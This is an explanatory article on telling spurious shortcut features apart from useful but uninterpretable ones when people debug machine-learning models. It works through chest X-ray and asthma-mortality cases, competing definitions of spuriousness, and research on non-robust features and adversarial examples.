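# Telling spurious shortcuts from useful but uninterpretable features when people debug a model

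## Background: learned features, explanations and the reviewer's two possible errors

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. To build one that detects pneumonia, a developer collects chest X-rays labelled with diagnoses, and a training procedure adjusts millions of numbers inside the model until its outputs agree with the diagnoses. The model thereby acquires features, which here means functions of the input that it computes internally and uses to predict. One feature may respond to a white patch in the lung, another to lettering in the corner of the film. The developer does not choose these features and usually does not know what they are.

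Debugging a model means finding out which features it relies on and deciding which should stay. Core features are related to the target as part of the intended task, and that relationship holds wherever the model is used. Spurious features predict the target in the training data, but the model should not rely on them. Researchers have several competing definitions of what makes a feature spurious. A decision rule that relies on a spurious feature is a shortcut. Other features predict well for reasons that the reviewer, the person who judges them, cannot understand. An unfamiliar core feature and a spurious one can look much alike to that person.

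### Why a model uses whatever predicts

Training minimises a loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions move away from the correct labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a simplified version for two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The classifier computes a weighted sum of features, b + Σ w_f·f(x), and predicts the class from its sign. The simplest loss is −E[y·(b + Σ w_f·f(x))], where y is the true label and E is the average over the data. If one weight w_f increases slightly, the loss falls by that increase times E[y·f(x)], which is the correlation between the feature and the label once every feature has mean zero and unit variance. No other property of the feature enters the calculation, so it makes no difference whether a person could see it, name it or approve of it. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that classifiers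 tend to use any available signal, even one that looks incomprehensible to humans.

A model may also learn a spurious feature first and then fail to learn the true rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved this for a small two-layer network. Each input is a list of d entries, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 when the first two entries differ and −1 when they agree, so neither entry predicts it alone. The third entry equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples. The network learns the third entry first, exponentially fast. Once it classifies most examples with confidence, their loss is too small to drive much learning of the true rule. Accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the third entry agrees with the label and 0% where it disagrees. This happens with roughly as much data as the network would need to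 learn the true rule if the third entry carried no information. The theorem requires λ to shrink as d grows, so the correlation is extreme. For a fixed λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the spurious feature.

Developers normally check a model on a test set, which consists of examples they held back from training. A distribution is a source of examples in which each kind appears with a certain frequency. The model learns from examples in the training distribution and is scored on examples from the test distribution, while the deployment distribution supplies the inputs and labels that occur when the model is in use. Developers commonly split one collection at random, which makes the training and test distributions identical but does not ensure that the deployment distribution matches them.

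A shortcut lowers accuracy only on examples where the spurious feature and the label disagree. Such examples are rare or missing if the test data share the training data's correlation. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network trained on pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A model could sort them by shape, by position or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and all three rules would score the same on a test set with the same layout. Their network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects moved. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method that deliberately produces several models with similar scores on familiar data but different behaviour elsewhere.

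Splitting the test set can help expose a shortcut if someone already suspects which feature to split on. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a result from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who examined a model for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.940 on images that showed a chest drain and 0.770 on images that did not. A drain is the treatment for pneumothorax, so the patients who still need a diagnosis are the ones without a drain.

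### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reported the best-known case of this kind in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and Indiana University's patient network. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of Indiana's. A model they trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on Indiana's.

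Much of the first figure does not depend on the lungs. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient scores 0.861 on the same test, because about nine in ten of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about four in five of the others came from the NIH. The trained network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone.

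A network can use this information only if it can recognise the hospital, so Zech and colleagues trained a second network solely to identify where an image came from. It correctly classified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Heatmaps of its decisions highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the field to mark the patient's left or right side, and whose appearance often differs by site. Retellings, including one by Geirhos and colleagues, tend to conflate the two networks and attribute the token to the pneumonia model, but the published study shows it only for the hospital network. A companion blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, partly supports the attribution with heatmaps of a pneumonia model. These show positive weight on side markers, the printed word PORTABLE and the image edges, and in one case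 negative weight on the part of the lung that looked infected. Neither source reports erasing the token to measure how much the predictions changed.

The better evidence is an experiment on the training data. Zech and colleagues drew cohorts of 20,000 patients, 5% of whom had pneumonia, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the rate was 5% at each hospital, AUC was 0.739 on the two training hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, AUC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and was 0.641 at Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the confidence intervals around its two AUCs overlap, so the rise on the training hospitals is more certain than the fall at Indiana. Eight years later, *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) still gives shortcuts from image acquisition and patient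 selection as a reason why chest X-ray models generalize poorly between institutions.

### What a reviewer sees

A heatmap scores each region of an input by how far it pushed the output up or down, and overlays the scores on the image as colours. It locates influential regions well but is poor at identifying which property the model used. Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* that an image's overall brightness has no location, and that a hot spot on an object doesn't show which of the object's properties mattered.

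Top-activating examples are the images to which a neuron, a single computing unit inside the model, responds most strongly. The reviewer picks a neuron, looks at its images and guesses what they have in common. The guess can fail because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, as Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) note in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*. A counterfactual image is a copy of an input that has been edited, usually by a second, generative network, to change the model's answer. The reviewer compares the copy with the original to find what changed.

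To test a named concept, the reviewer starts with a word, such as "ruler", and images that do and do not show one. A linear classifier finds the direction in the model's activations (the numbers its neurons output) that separates the two sets of images. The derivative of the model's output along that direction measures how strongly the output depends on it. Janizek and colleagues automated the labelling to screen the 20,000 most common English words, but this still misses concepts outside that list.

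A sparse autoencoder is a second network that needs no list of concepts. It rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few units, called latents, drawn from a large set, in the hope that each latent stands for one thing. The reviewer has to name the latents, often by using top-activating examples again.

### The debugging loop

People use all these displays in a cycle of four steps: they find the features, judge them, correct the model and test it again. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), a survey of work on text models, describes the same cycle as explanation, feedback and update, which people repeat to fix the important bugs first and the finer ones later. In *Reveal to Revise* (2023), Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues automated much of the work for medical images.

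Shortcuts can be hard to find. One model that estimated children's age from hand X-rays relied on the lead letter "L" that radiologists place beside the hand. Because the dataset scales all hands to a similar size, the letter appears larger next to a small child's hand. Inspecting the model's internal concepts revealed this, but searching for unusual clusters of explanations did not. An audit can also make the opposite mistake and flag a feature that the model ignores. Janizek and colleagues built artificial datasets in which a feature's correlation with the label reversed between training and audit. A method that only correlated image contents with outputs got the direction of that feature's effect right 18% of the time, compared with 92% for their own method, which uses the model's activations and gradients.

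An odd pattern in a model's reasoning may be a shortcut, but Pahde and colleagues warn in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that it can also be clinically valid behaviour that the model rarely uses. They leave experts to decide which it is. How reliably experts or anyone else can tell the two apart is an empirical question.

*Reveal to Revise* gives an idea of how much correction can change a skin-lesion model. Over three rounds, Pahde and colleagues trained the model further with penalties for relying on skin markers, then band-aids, then rulers. They kept the earlier penalties in each new round so that the model would not relearn those shortcuts. The share of heatmap relevance that fell on band-aids dropped from 45.5% to 15.7%, and accuracy on images with pasted-in band-aids rose from 71.5% to 74.5%. Accuracy on the ordinary test set went from 80.1% to 79.9%, so a developer who checked only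 that number would have seen no benefit from the correction.

### Wrong removal and wrong retention

Suppose, as an invented example, that the pneumonia model relies on the metal token and also on a faint texture in the lower lung. Switching off the texture feature lowers the test score, but radiologists who study its top-activating images see nothing they can name. The texture could be an early sign of infection, too slight to see, that would appear at any hospital, or it could be a trace of how Mount Sinai's scanners or software process an image. Its position inside the lung does not rule out a scanner or software trace. In Zech and colleagues' hospital-identification network, an average of 36 out of 49 image regions were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty, so traces of the hospital extend well beyond the corners of the image.

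| | Reviewer keeps the feature | Reviewer removes the feature |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature would help in deployment** | Correct: the texture marks infection and goes on finding it | **Wrong removal:** the texture marked infection, and the model now misses patients it would have caught |
| **Feature fails or does harm in deployment** | **Wrong retention:** the token stays, and predictions go astray at a hospital with other markers | Correct: the model loses the token and has to rely on the lungs |

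The test score does little to help the reviewer tell the cells apart. It falls when the reviewer removes either a valid texture or the token, since both predicted pneumonia in the test data.

A reviewer with hundreds of features to check needs a rule for deciding which to remove. Suppose the reviewer estimates the probability p that each feature will fail in deployment, and removes every feature whose p exceeds a threshold t. Lowering t can only add to the features removed. Some of the additions are shortcuts, which reduces wrong retention, and some are sound features that merely looked suspicious, which increases wrong removal. Raising t does the reverse. A reviewer who removed every feature nobody could explain would never wrongly retain an unexplained feature, but would discard the texture even if it were a sign of infection. Keeping every feature that raises the test score would retain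 both the texture and the token.

The choice of t depends on how much harm each error does. If a wrong removal does harm R and a wrong retention does harm K, the expected harm is (1 − p)·R from removing a feature and p·K from keeping it. Removal therefore does less expected harm when p is greater than R/(R + K). If wrong retention is nine times as harmful as wrong removal, the threshold is 0.1, and the reviewer should remove even a feature that is 80% likely to be sound.

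Even a correct judgement can lead to a bad outcome, because two features may share neurons, and suppressing one then weakens the other. Pahde and colleagues (2025) call this "collateral damage". For example, a reviewer who is right about the token could still weaken a valid lung feature by suppressing the token's feature.

The trade-off holds for fixed evidence. If films from a fourth hospital were added, the texture's p would move towards 0 if it still predicted pneumonia there and towards 1 if it didn't. With similar evidence for every feature, both errors could become less common without changing t.

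## What makes a feature spurious

The threshold rule for removing features depends on the probability that a feature will fail in deployment, and a reviewer cannot estimate that probability without deciding what counts as failure. Researchers often leave that choice unstated. Eisenstein (2022) notes in *Informativeness and Invariance* that people often refer to spurious correlations without formally defining them. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, still found no agreed definition of a shortcut. The definitions in use classify some features differently, so a reviewer's choice of definition decides whether those features count as spurious.

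### Correlation without causation

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. It arises by chance or because a confounder influences both variables. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, use the moon as an example. Its phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so the two are correlated. The relation is U-shaped, because the largest tides come at both full moon and new moon, but a model can learn that too. The usual test for causation is to change one variable and see whether the other changes. Lighting a beach with floodlights would not affect the tides, so the correlation is spurious. Yet a model that forecast tides from moonlight might do reasonably well, because the moon's phase will keep linking the two.

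The statistical sense is also hard to apply. Nobody changed one thing at a time to produce the training data, so the developer has to infer causes from correlations. Applied strictly, the test would also label as spurious the white patch that pneumonia leaves on an X-ray, because the patch is an effect of the disease and removing it from the image would not cure the patient. A reviewer therefore has to accept the effects of a disease as well as its causes. But by that standard the grass behind a cow might also count as legitimate, since the farmer put the animal in a pasture because it is a cow.

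### Four criteria from 287 papers

Bell and Wang studied what machine-learning researchers mean by "spurious" in practice. They searched an index of research papers for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers with at least one citation and a free copy. From a random 200 they kept the 49 that were relevant and of adequate quality, and they added 16 much-cited works from the bibliographies. Each read these 65 papers separately and noted why each paper treated a correlation as bad. They then compared notes and agreed on a list of categories. With an assistant, they applied the list to the remaining 513 papers, of which 222 passed the same screening.

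Only 12 of the resulting 287 papers used a causal definition. Generalizability appeared in 126, relevance in 104, harmfulness in 80 and human-likeness in 53, and a paper could fall into more than one category. Two people developed the categories by reading the first 65 papers, so the order of these four matters less than the gap between each of them and the causal definition.

Under the generalizability criterion, a correlation is spurious if it fails to hold on data the model has not seen. Bell and Wang object that papers rarely specify which data. Every correlation fails under some imaginable distribution, so requiring correlations to hold everywhere would make them all spurious. Even a "natural" change of distribution is ambiguous, since it might mean photographs from another city or from another continent, and a feature that still works in the first case could fail in the second.

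A feature is relevant if it is pertinent to the task, but papers leave "relevant" undefined, so what counts depends on the available labels. One picture in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, shows an angler holding a tench. The 1,000 labels include "sturgeon" and "scuba diver" but not "angler" or "person", so only the pixels of the fish count as relevant. For pictures of landbirds and waterbirds, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats the background as spurious when the model should classify a bird by its own characteristics. If the developer wants a classification by habitat, the background becomes relevant and the bird's appearance becomes spurious.

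Some researchers call a correlation spurious if a model that uses it would harm people. Under this definition, someone has to decide which harms count. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, and models trained to recognise hair colour tend to use gender. Papers call this spurious because gender is a protected attribute, although Bell and Wang doubt that using gender here does much harm. An image generator that draws nearly every nurse as a woman matches the present workforce but still reinforces a stereotype, so the developer also has to decide whether to show the workforce as it is or as it might be.

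By the standard of human-likeness, a correlation is spurious if a person doing the same task would not use it. Applying this standard requires knowing how people do the task, and no complete account exists for vision. Most psychological experiments recruit people from rich Western societies, and some findings about visual perception change substantially when researchers repeat the experiments elsewhere. Developers also may not want human-like features, since in fields such as medical diagnosis many of them hope their models will do better than people.

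Bell and Wang conclude that whether a feature is spurious depends on how the data relate to the developer's expectations. They are right that the choice of criterion depends on those expectations. But once a developer has specified a deployment distribution, whether a correlation holds there does not depend on what anyone expects.

### A formal definition and its gaps

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give the generalizability criterion a mathematical form. Let z be the model's input and y the target it predicts. Divide z into two parts, z_core and z_spurious. The pairs (z, y) follow one distribution in training and another in deployment. The second part is spurious if both of these conditions hold:

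- P_train(y | z_core, z_spurious) ≠ P_train(y | z_core)
- P_deploy(y | z_core, z_spurious) = P_deploy(y | z_core)

P(y | …) is the probability of each value of the target given whatever follows the bar, and the subscript indicates the distribution. The first condition means that the spurious feature helps predict the target in training even when the core feature is already known. The second means that it adds no such help in deployment.

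Suppose, with invented numbers, that some photographs are so blurred that the animal's shape fits a cow and a camel equally well, so the probability of a cow given the shape is 0.5. In the training data, 95% of blurred animals on grass are cows, so the grass raises the probability to 0.95. The grass is spurious at a zoo that keeps both species on grass, where the probability returns to 0.5, but not on a dairy farm, where the grass would remain informative.

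Tanaka and colleagues use a model to predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a given task. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they encounter, so stretching the values unevenly changes the model's input but not the right answer. This let them construct a suitable deployment distribution from stretched tasks. A model with all the features explained 85% of the variance on the original tasks and 23% on the stretched ones, while one limited to features that stretching does not affect explained 45% on both. Most reviewers have no transformation as certain to preserve the right answer, so they have to guess at the deployment distribution.

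The definition also misses an important class of shortcuts: features that a model can adopt because they are easy to learn, even though they add no information beyond the core feature. If the core feature fully determines the label, no other feature can add information, so the first condition never holds. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's data, the first two entries determine the label, so the third is not spurious by this definition, even though their network relied on it.

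Li and colleagues avoid this by looking at the model's answers. To compare feature α with feature β, they take pairs of inputs that differ in α and agree in β. Each pair gains 1 point if the model gives both inputs the same answer and loses 1 point if their true labels match. S_α is the average score over these pairs, and S_β is the average over pairs that differ in β and agree in α. Feature α is a shortcut relative to β if S_α is smaller than S_β, and half the difference measures the bias.

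A model could sort the stars and moons of Geirhos and colleagues purely by position. It would give different answers for two stars in differently labelled positions, even though their labels match, so S for position is 0 − 1 = −1. It would give the same answer for a star and a moon in the same position, even though their labels differ, so S for shape is 1 − 0 = 1. The bias is (1 − (−1))/2 = 1, the maximum. The drawback is that the core feature has to match the label without exception. Li and colleagues prove that, if such a feature exists, any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut relative to it, so a reviewer who already knows that the model makes mistakes learns little from finding one.

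### Irrelevant and insufficient features

A feature can be a bad basis for a decision on its own but still be necessary. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses two probabilities to distinguish such features from irrelevant ones.

The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that the correct label of an example with the feature and label y would change if the feature were replaced with something else that fits the context. In symbols, PN = P(Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y), where X is the feature, x is its present value, and Y(X ≠ x) is the label the example would have had after the replacement. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that inserting the feature into an example that lacks it and has a different label would change the correct label to y, or PS = P(Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y). Both are averages over the contexts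 in which the feature could occur.

A model that classifies film reviews might associate the word "Titanic" with praise because the reviews of famous films in its training data were mostly favourable. Replacing the title with another doesn't change whether a review is favourable, so the word's probability of necessity (PN) and probability of sufficiency (PS) are both zero. Deleting "not" from a sentence often reverses the meaning, so its PN is high, but inserting it does not reliably make a review negative, so its PS is low. Joshi and colleagues define spuriousness as 1 − PS, which makes both words spurious. They acknowledge that context can change the effect of almost any feature, so a literal reading would make every feature spurious, and they suggest tolerating small values.

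PN is the more useful number for a reviewer, because it predicts how much accuracy a model will lose if a feature is removed. Joshi and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They planted an irrelevant feature, a double exclamation mark that usually accompanied one of the labels, and compared it with a necessary one, the overlap in words between the two sentences. They then erased each feature step by step from the model's internal representation. Once the overlap was largely gone, accuracy fell steeply on the worst-affected group of examples. Erasing the exclamation marks made little difference. A model that overuses "not" or word overlap has to learn how the feature combines with the rest of the sentence, and it cannot do that if the reviewer has removed the feature.

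Some researchers reject the distinction. Gardner and colleagues, whom Eisenstein quotes, hold that all simple correlations between single input features and labels are spurious in language tasks, and that a good dataset should contain none. Joshi and colleagues reply that the correct label depends on a necessary word, so the model's output should too. Their own measure is hard to apply because nobody observes the label an example would have had if the feature were different, so a person has to read the altered examples and judge them. This is laborious when the feature is a word, and if nobody can perceive the feature, the person would not know what to replace.

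### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s a project at several American institutions tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The plan was to admit patients with a high predicted risk of death and treat the others at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods, using 9,847 hospital patients to build the models and 4,352 to evaluate them. One system in the project learned readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

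*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other patients. According to the abstract of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors thought that asthmatics probably also notice breathing trouble sooner and reach a doctor earlier. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the team considered them too risky to try on patients. The team could have corrected the asthma problem, but worried that a network might contain other rules of the same kind that nobody could see.

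Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model, which computes a separate, readable score for each feature and sums the scores, to data from 14,199 of these patients. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that early and aggressive treatment explained those two effects as well. They proposed deleting the asthma term or changing it so that asthma raised the predicted risk.

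Lasko, Strobl and Stead think this misdiagnoses the error (*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, 2023). The model correctly predicted how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive at home. The original researchers had openly assumed that the two probabilities would be similar for low-risk patients, but for asthmatics they were not.

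van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, call the first quantity the risk "under current care", and show the same confusion waiting to happen with a model of heart disease from New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure tablets, the model predicts an 11% risk over five years. Change only the entry for the tablets, and the prediction drops to 8%. She should certainly not stop taking them. The tablets probably mark an earlier history of high blood pressure, which the model does not include. They help to forecast her risk, but they mislead anyone who uses the forecast to decide about the tablets.

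Lasko and colleagues are right about the source of the error. Editing the asthma term leaves unchanged every other feature that was linked with survival through treatment, and records of hospital patients do not show how many asthmatics would have died at home. But Caruana and colleagues were right to judge the rule dangerous for the purpose the project had from the start.

The definitions also handle this case poorly. Asthma did lower deaths, by prompting intensive care, so the correlation is causal and not spurious in the statistical sense. Tanaka and colleagues' second condition requires a spurious feature to be uninformative in deployment, but asthma would be very informative among patients sent home, since it would predict more deaths instead of fewer. Asthma therefore isn't spurious under their definition, even though a feature whose meaning reverses is worse than one that becomes uninformative.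 Requiring instead that P(y | z_core, z_spurious) differ between training and deployment would cover the reversal, but it would also make sound features count as spurious whenever the disease simply became more common.

*Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (2017) makes the general point that when past decisions affected the training data, a model learns relationships that those decisions created and a new policy can undo. Using the model to decide admissions is a new policy. Testing it on more patients from the same hospitals under the old policy would not reveal the problem.

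### Four cases under seven definitions

The table applies each definition to asthma and three other cases. "Sound" means the definition gives no reason to call the feature spurious. In toxicity detection, where a model flags abusive comments, minority groups attract so much abuse online that a group's name predicts toxicity. A model that learns this also flags harmless comments in which people mention their own identity.

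| Definition | Grass behind cows | Moonlight and tides | Group names and toxicity | Asthma and survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Not causal** | Spurious: a cow on sand is still a cow | Spurious: the moon's phase drives both | Disputed: Bell and Wang call the link non-spurious, but adding a name to a harmless comment does not make it abusive | Sound: asthma led to treatment that saved lives |
| **Generalizability** | Spurious if deployment includes cows off grass | Sound | Sound on similar comments, spurious on a forum where members of the group talk | Sound under the old admission policy, spurious if the model sends asthmatics home |
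| **Relevance** | Spurious: the task is to name the animal | Undecided: light does not move water but reveals the phase | Undecided: the target of a remark can help to show that it is abuse | Sound: doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor |
| **Harmfulness** | Sound in a photo album | Sound unless a ship depends on it | Spurious: the model silences the people whom abuse targets | Spurious for admissions |
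| **Human-likeness** | Spurious: people recognise a cow on sand | Sound: people also infer tides from the moon | Spurious: readers do not mistake a neutral mention for abuse | Spurious: a doctor would expect a higher risk |
| **Tanaka and colleagues** | Spurious if grass stops adding to what the shape shows | Sound | Sound on similar comments | Sound: asthma stays informative, with the opposite meaning |
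| **Joshi and colleagues** | Spurious and irrelevant | Spurious and irrelevant | Spurious, but necessary in some insults | Spurious, with low PN: most survivors would have lived anyway |

No two definitions agree on all four cases. The statistical definition is the worst guide to debugging. It classes moonlight as spurious, though moonlight is the most dependable predictor of the four, and accepts asthma, though relying on it could have sent patients home to die. The relevance definition also accepts asthma, because doctors do think asthma matters. They object to the direction of its effect, which the definition does not consider. In the toxicity case, the correlation may hold in deployment and overall accuracy may stay high while the model fails one group of users, so a reviewer who looks only at generalization could miss the damage.

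### Features that nobody can explain

People understand all four of these features. The choice between human-likeness and generalizability matters even more for features they do not understand. Bell and Wang quote a paper by Yue and colleagues that counts a correlation as spurious if people would not identify it as a rationale for the prediction. An uninterpretable feature is one that reviewers cannot perceive, cannot name, or cannot connect with a known mechanism. Reviewers cannot point to a lung texture as a reason if they cannot perceive it, cannot put that reason into words if they cannot name it, and cannot explain why it bears on pneumonia if they know of no mechanism. The criterion therefore makes every uninterpretable feature spurious by definition. The texture would still count as spurious if evidence showed that it predicts pneumonia at a hundred hospitals, unless that evidence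 also helped someone understand it.

Generalizability leaves the matter open. A reviewer can count how often the texture predicts correctly at a new hospital without any idea of what it is. (Li and colleagues mention another usage, which equates shortcuts with non-robust features, those that a tiny change to the input can destroy. It too makes no reference to what people understand.)

Human-likeness can also be too lenient a test of whether a feature is spurious. Lasko and colleagues point out that radiologists want to know who ordered a film and why, and that pathologists ask what led to the biopsy. They see no reason a model should not use such information if it can infer it. But these cues depend on how a particular hospital works, so a model that used them as a human does could still fail at another hospital.

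### What a reviewer has to state first

Before judging a feature, a reviewer has to write down the task more specifically than "predict the risk of death." Van Geloven and colleagues argue that developers should say at the outset which treatment decision a model will support, and should predict the risk under each option the doctor is considering. The reviewer also has to specify the deployment population, including the hospitals, the kinds of patient, and the treatment policy that will be in force once doctors act on the model's predictions. The reviewer must then say which harms count and who would bear them, since these determine the values of R and K in the threshold rule and whether a failure confined to one group is acceptable.

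A hospital should keep the asthma feature if it wants to forecast deaths among the patients it admits under its present rules, perhaps to plan staffing. To decide whom to send home, it would need to give the feature a different weight, and it would have to look beyond its inpatient records to find that weight.

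## Predictive features that people cannot interpret

A reviewer who has written down the task, the deployment population and the harms can check the asthma feature against them because asthma is a familiar concept. Many learned features don't correspond to any familiar concept. People call a feature uninterpretable for three reasons, and what a reviewer can do about it depends partly on which reason applies.

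People cannot perceive some features. Many animals have more kinds of colour-detecting retinal cell than most people, so a patch of feathers can look striking to a bird and uniformly dull to a birdwatcher. Buckner (2020) argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that the contrast is a real property of the plumage even though people cannot see it. A suitable camera would make it visible.

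People can see other features but have no name for them. Buckner describes experiments by Zhou and Firestone, who showed volunteers computer-generated images that look like nonsense but that image classifiers label with confidence. When asked to guess the classifier's label, the volunteers did far better than chance on most of the images. They must have seen something relevant, even if they couldn't name it. More examples might help a reviewer name such a feature.

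People can also understand what a feature measures without knowing why it predicts the outcome. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, for example, a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers could only guess why. Examining such a feature more closely does not help, so the reviewer needs evidence from outside the model.

Most of the experimental work concerns imperceptible features, because researchers can manufacture them.

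### Useful and robust features

An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly to make a model get it wrong. For example, a network recognised a panda in a photograph, then called it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after researchers added pixel changes too faint to see. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that such changes alter features that really do predict the label. Many researchers had regarded the errors as defects, caused for instance by a model fitting noise in its training data.

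With each feature f rescaled to mean zero and unit variance, and the label y again +1 or −1, their definitions are:

- A feature is ρ-useful if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ greater than zero.
- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful if E[inf y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, where δ is a change that an adversary may make to the input and "inf" picks the most damaging one.
- A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0.

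Suppose a pixel always equals 0.1 times the label y, which is either 1 or −1. Multiplying the pixel by 10 gives a feature f(x) = 10x = y with unit variance and a usefulness of E[y·y] = 1, the highest possible. If an adversary can shift the pixel by up to 0.2, the worst shift reverses its sign, so the feature equals −y and its usefulness falls to −1. A second pixel that equals the label itself also has a usefulness of 1, but the same attack only lowers it to 0.8. Because both pixels are equally useful without an attack, ordinary training gives no incentive to prefer the second.

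The verdict depends on which changes the adversary may make. If no shift can exceed 0.05, the first pixel keeps a usefulness of 0.5 and counts as robust. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives the general formula for a feature that is a weighted sum of pixels with weights a:

robust usefulness = E[y·f(x)] − ε·‖a‖\*/‖a‖_Σ

Here ε is the size of the largest permitted change, ‖a‖\* is the most that a change of size one can move the weighted sum, and ‖a‖_Σ is the sum's standard deviation over the data. For the first pixel the subtracted term is 0.2/0.1 = 2, which gives 1 − 2 = −1 as before. A feature is therefore fragile if it varies little between natural images compared with how far the adversary can move it.

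These definitions depend on human judgement only through the choice of permitted changes, so "non-robust" and "uninterpretable" do not mean the same thing. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) suggests that an attack meant to make a model classify a dog as an aeroplane may make the picture slightly bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. Anyone can name blueness, even if the shift is too small to notice. Conversely, a history of chest pain is robust because no tiny change to the input can erase it, but its robustness does not explain why it predicts survival.

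### Learning from wrongly labelled pictures

Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, to test whether real photographs contain useful, non-robust features. They first trained an ordinary network. For each training picture, they then chose a target class, altered the pixels slightly until the network assigned the picture to that class, and replaced the label with the target. To a person, the altered pictures look ordinary but mislabeled. The researchers trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels.

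In one version, they drew the targets at random, so the visible content of a picture was almost unrelated to its new label. In the other, each class had a fixed target, so every cat picture might be relabeled "deer", for example. The second version is the harsher test because a network that learned from the visible cat would misclassify every normal cat as a deer. They also ran both versions on a reduced form of ImageNet.

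| Training pictures | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on normal ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated that part of the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%.

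The result could also explain why an adversarial example, a picture altered to fool one network, often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target pictures. Attacks on the original network more often fooled the designs that scored higher on normal pictures, as we would expect if networks tend to learn the same non-robust features.

### Copying and leakage

The wrong labels came from a trained network, so they contain information about it. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argued that the second network was partly recovering the first, a process called distillation, and showed that this works without altering any pixels. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it scored 63.1% on the CIFAR-10 test set, and had it label the 50,000 training pictures. Wallace then trained a new network on only the 18,768 pictures that the first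 had mislabeled, keeping the wrong labels. The new network scored 49.7% on the normal test set. In another experiment, a network that reads handwritten digits assigned digits to pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labeled "8". A second network trained only on the clothes and those labels then read digits with 91% accuracy.

The original team, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, replied to this and other criticisms in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They say that they also think features are copied, and that copying could not help on normal pictures unless the copied features predicted the labels there. They suggest that Wallace's first network associated green backgrounds with frogs, and so mistook a horse in a green scene for a frog. A second network that learns from this error will also associate green with frogs, and will often be right.

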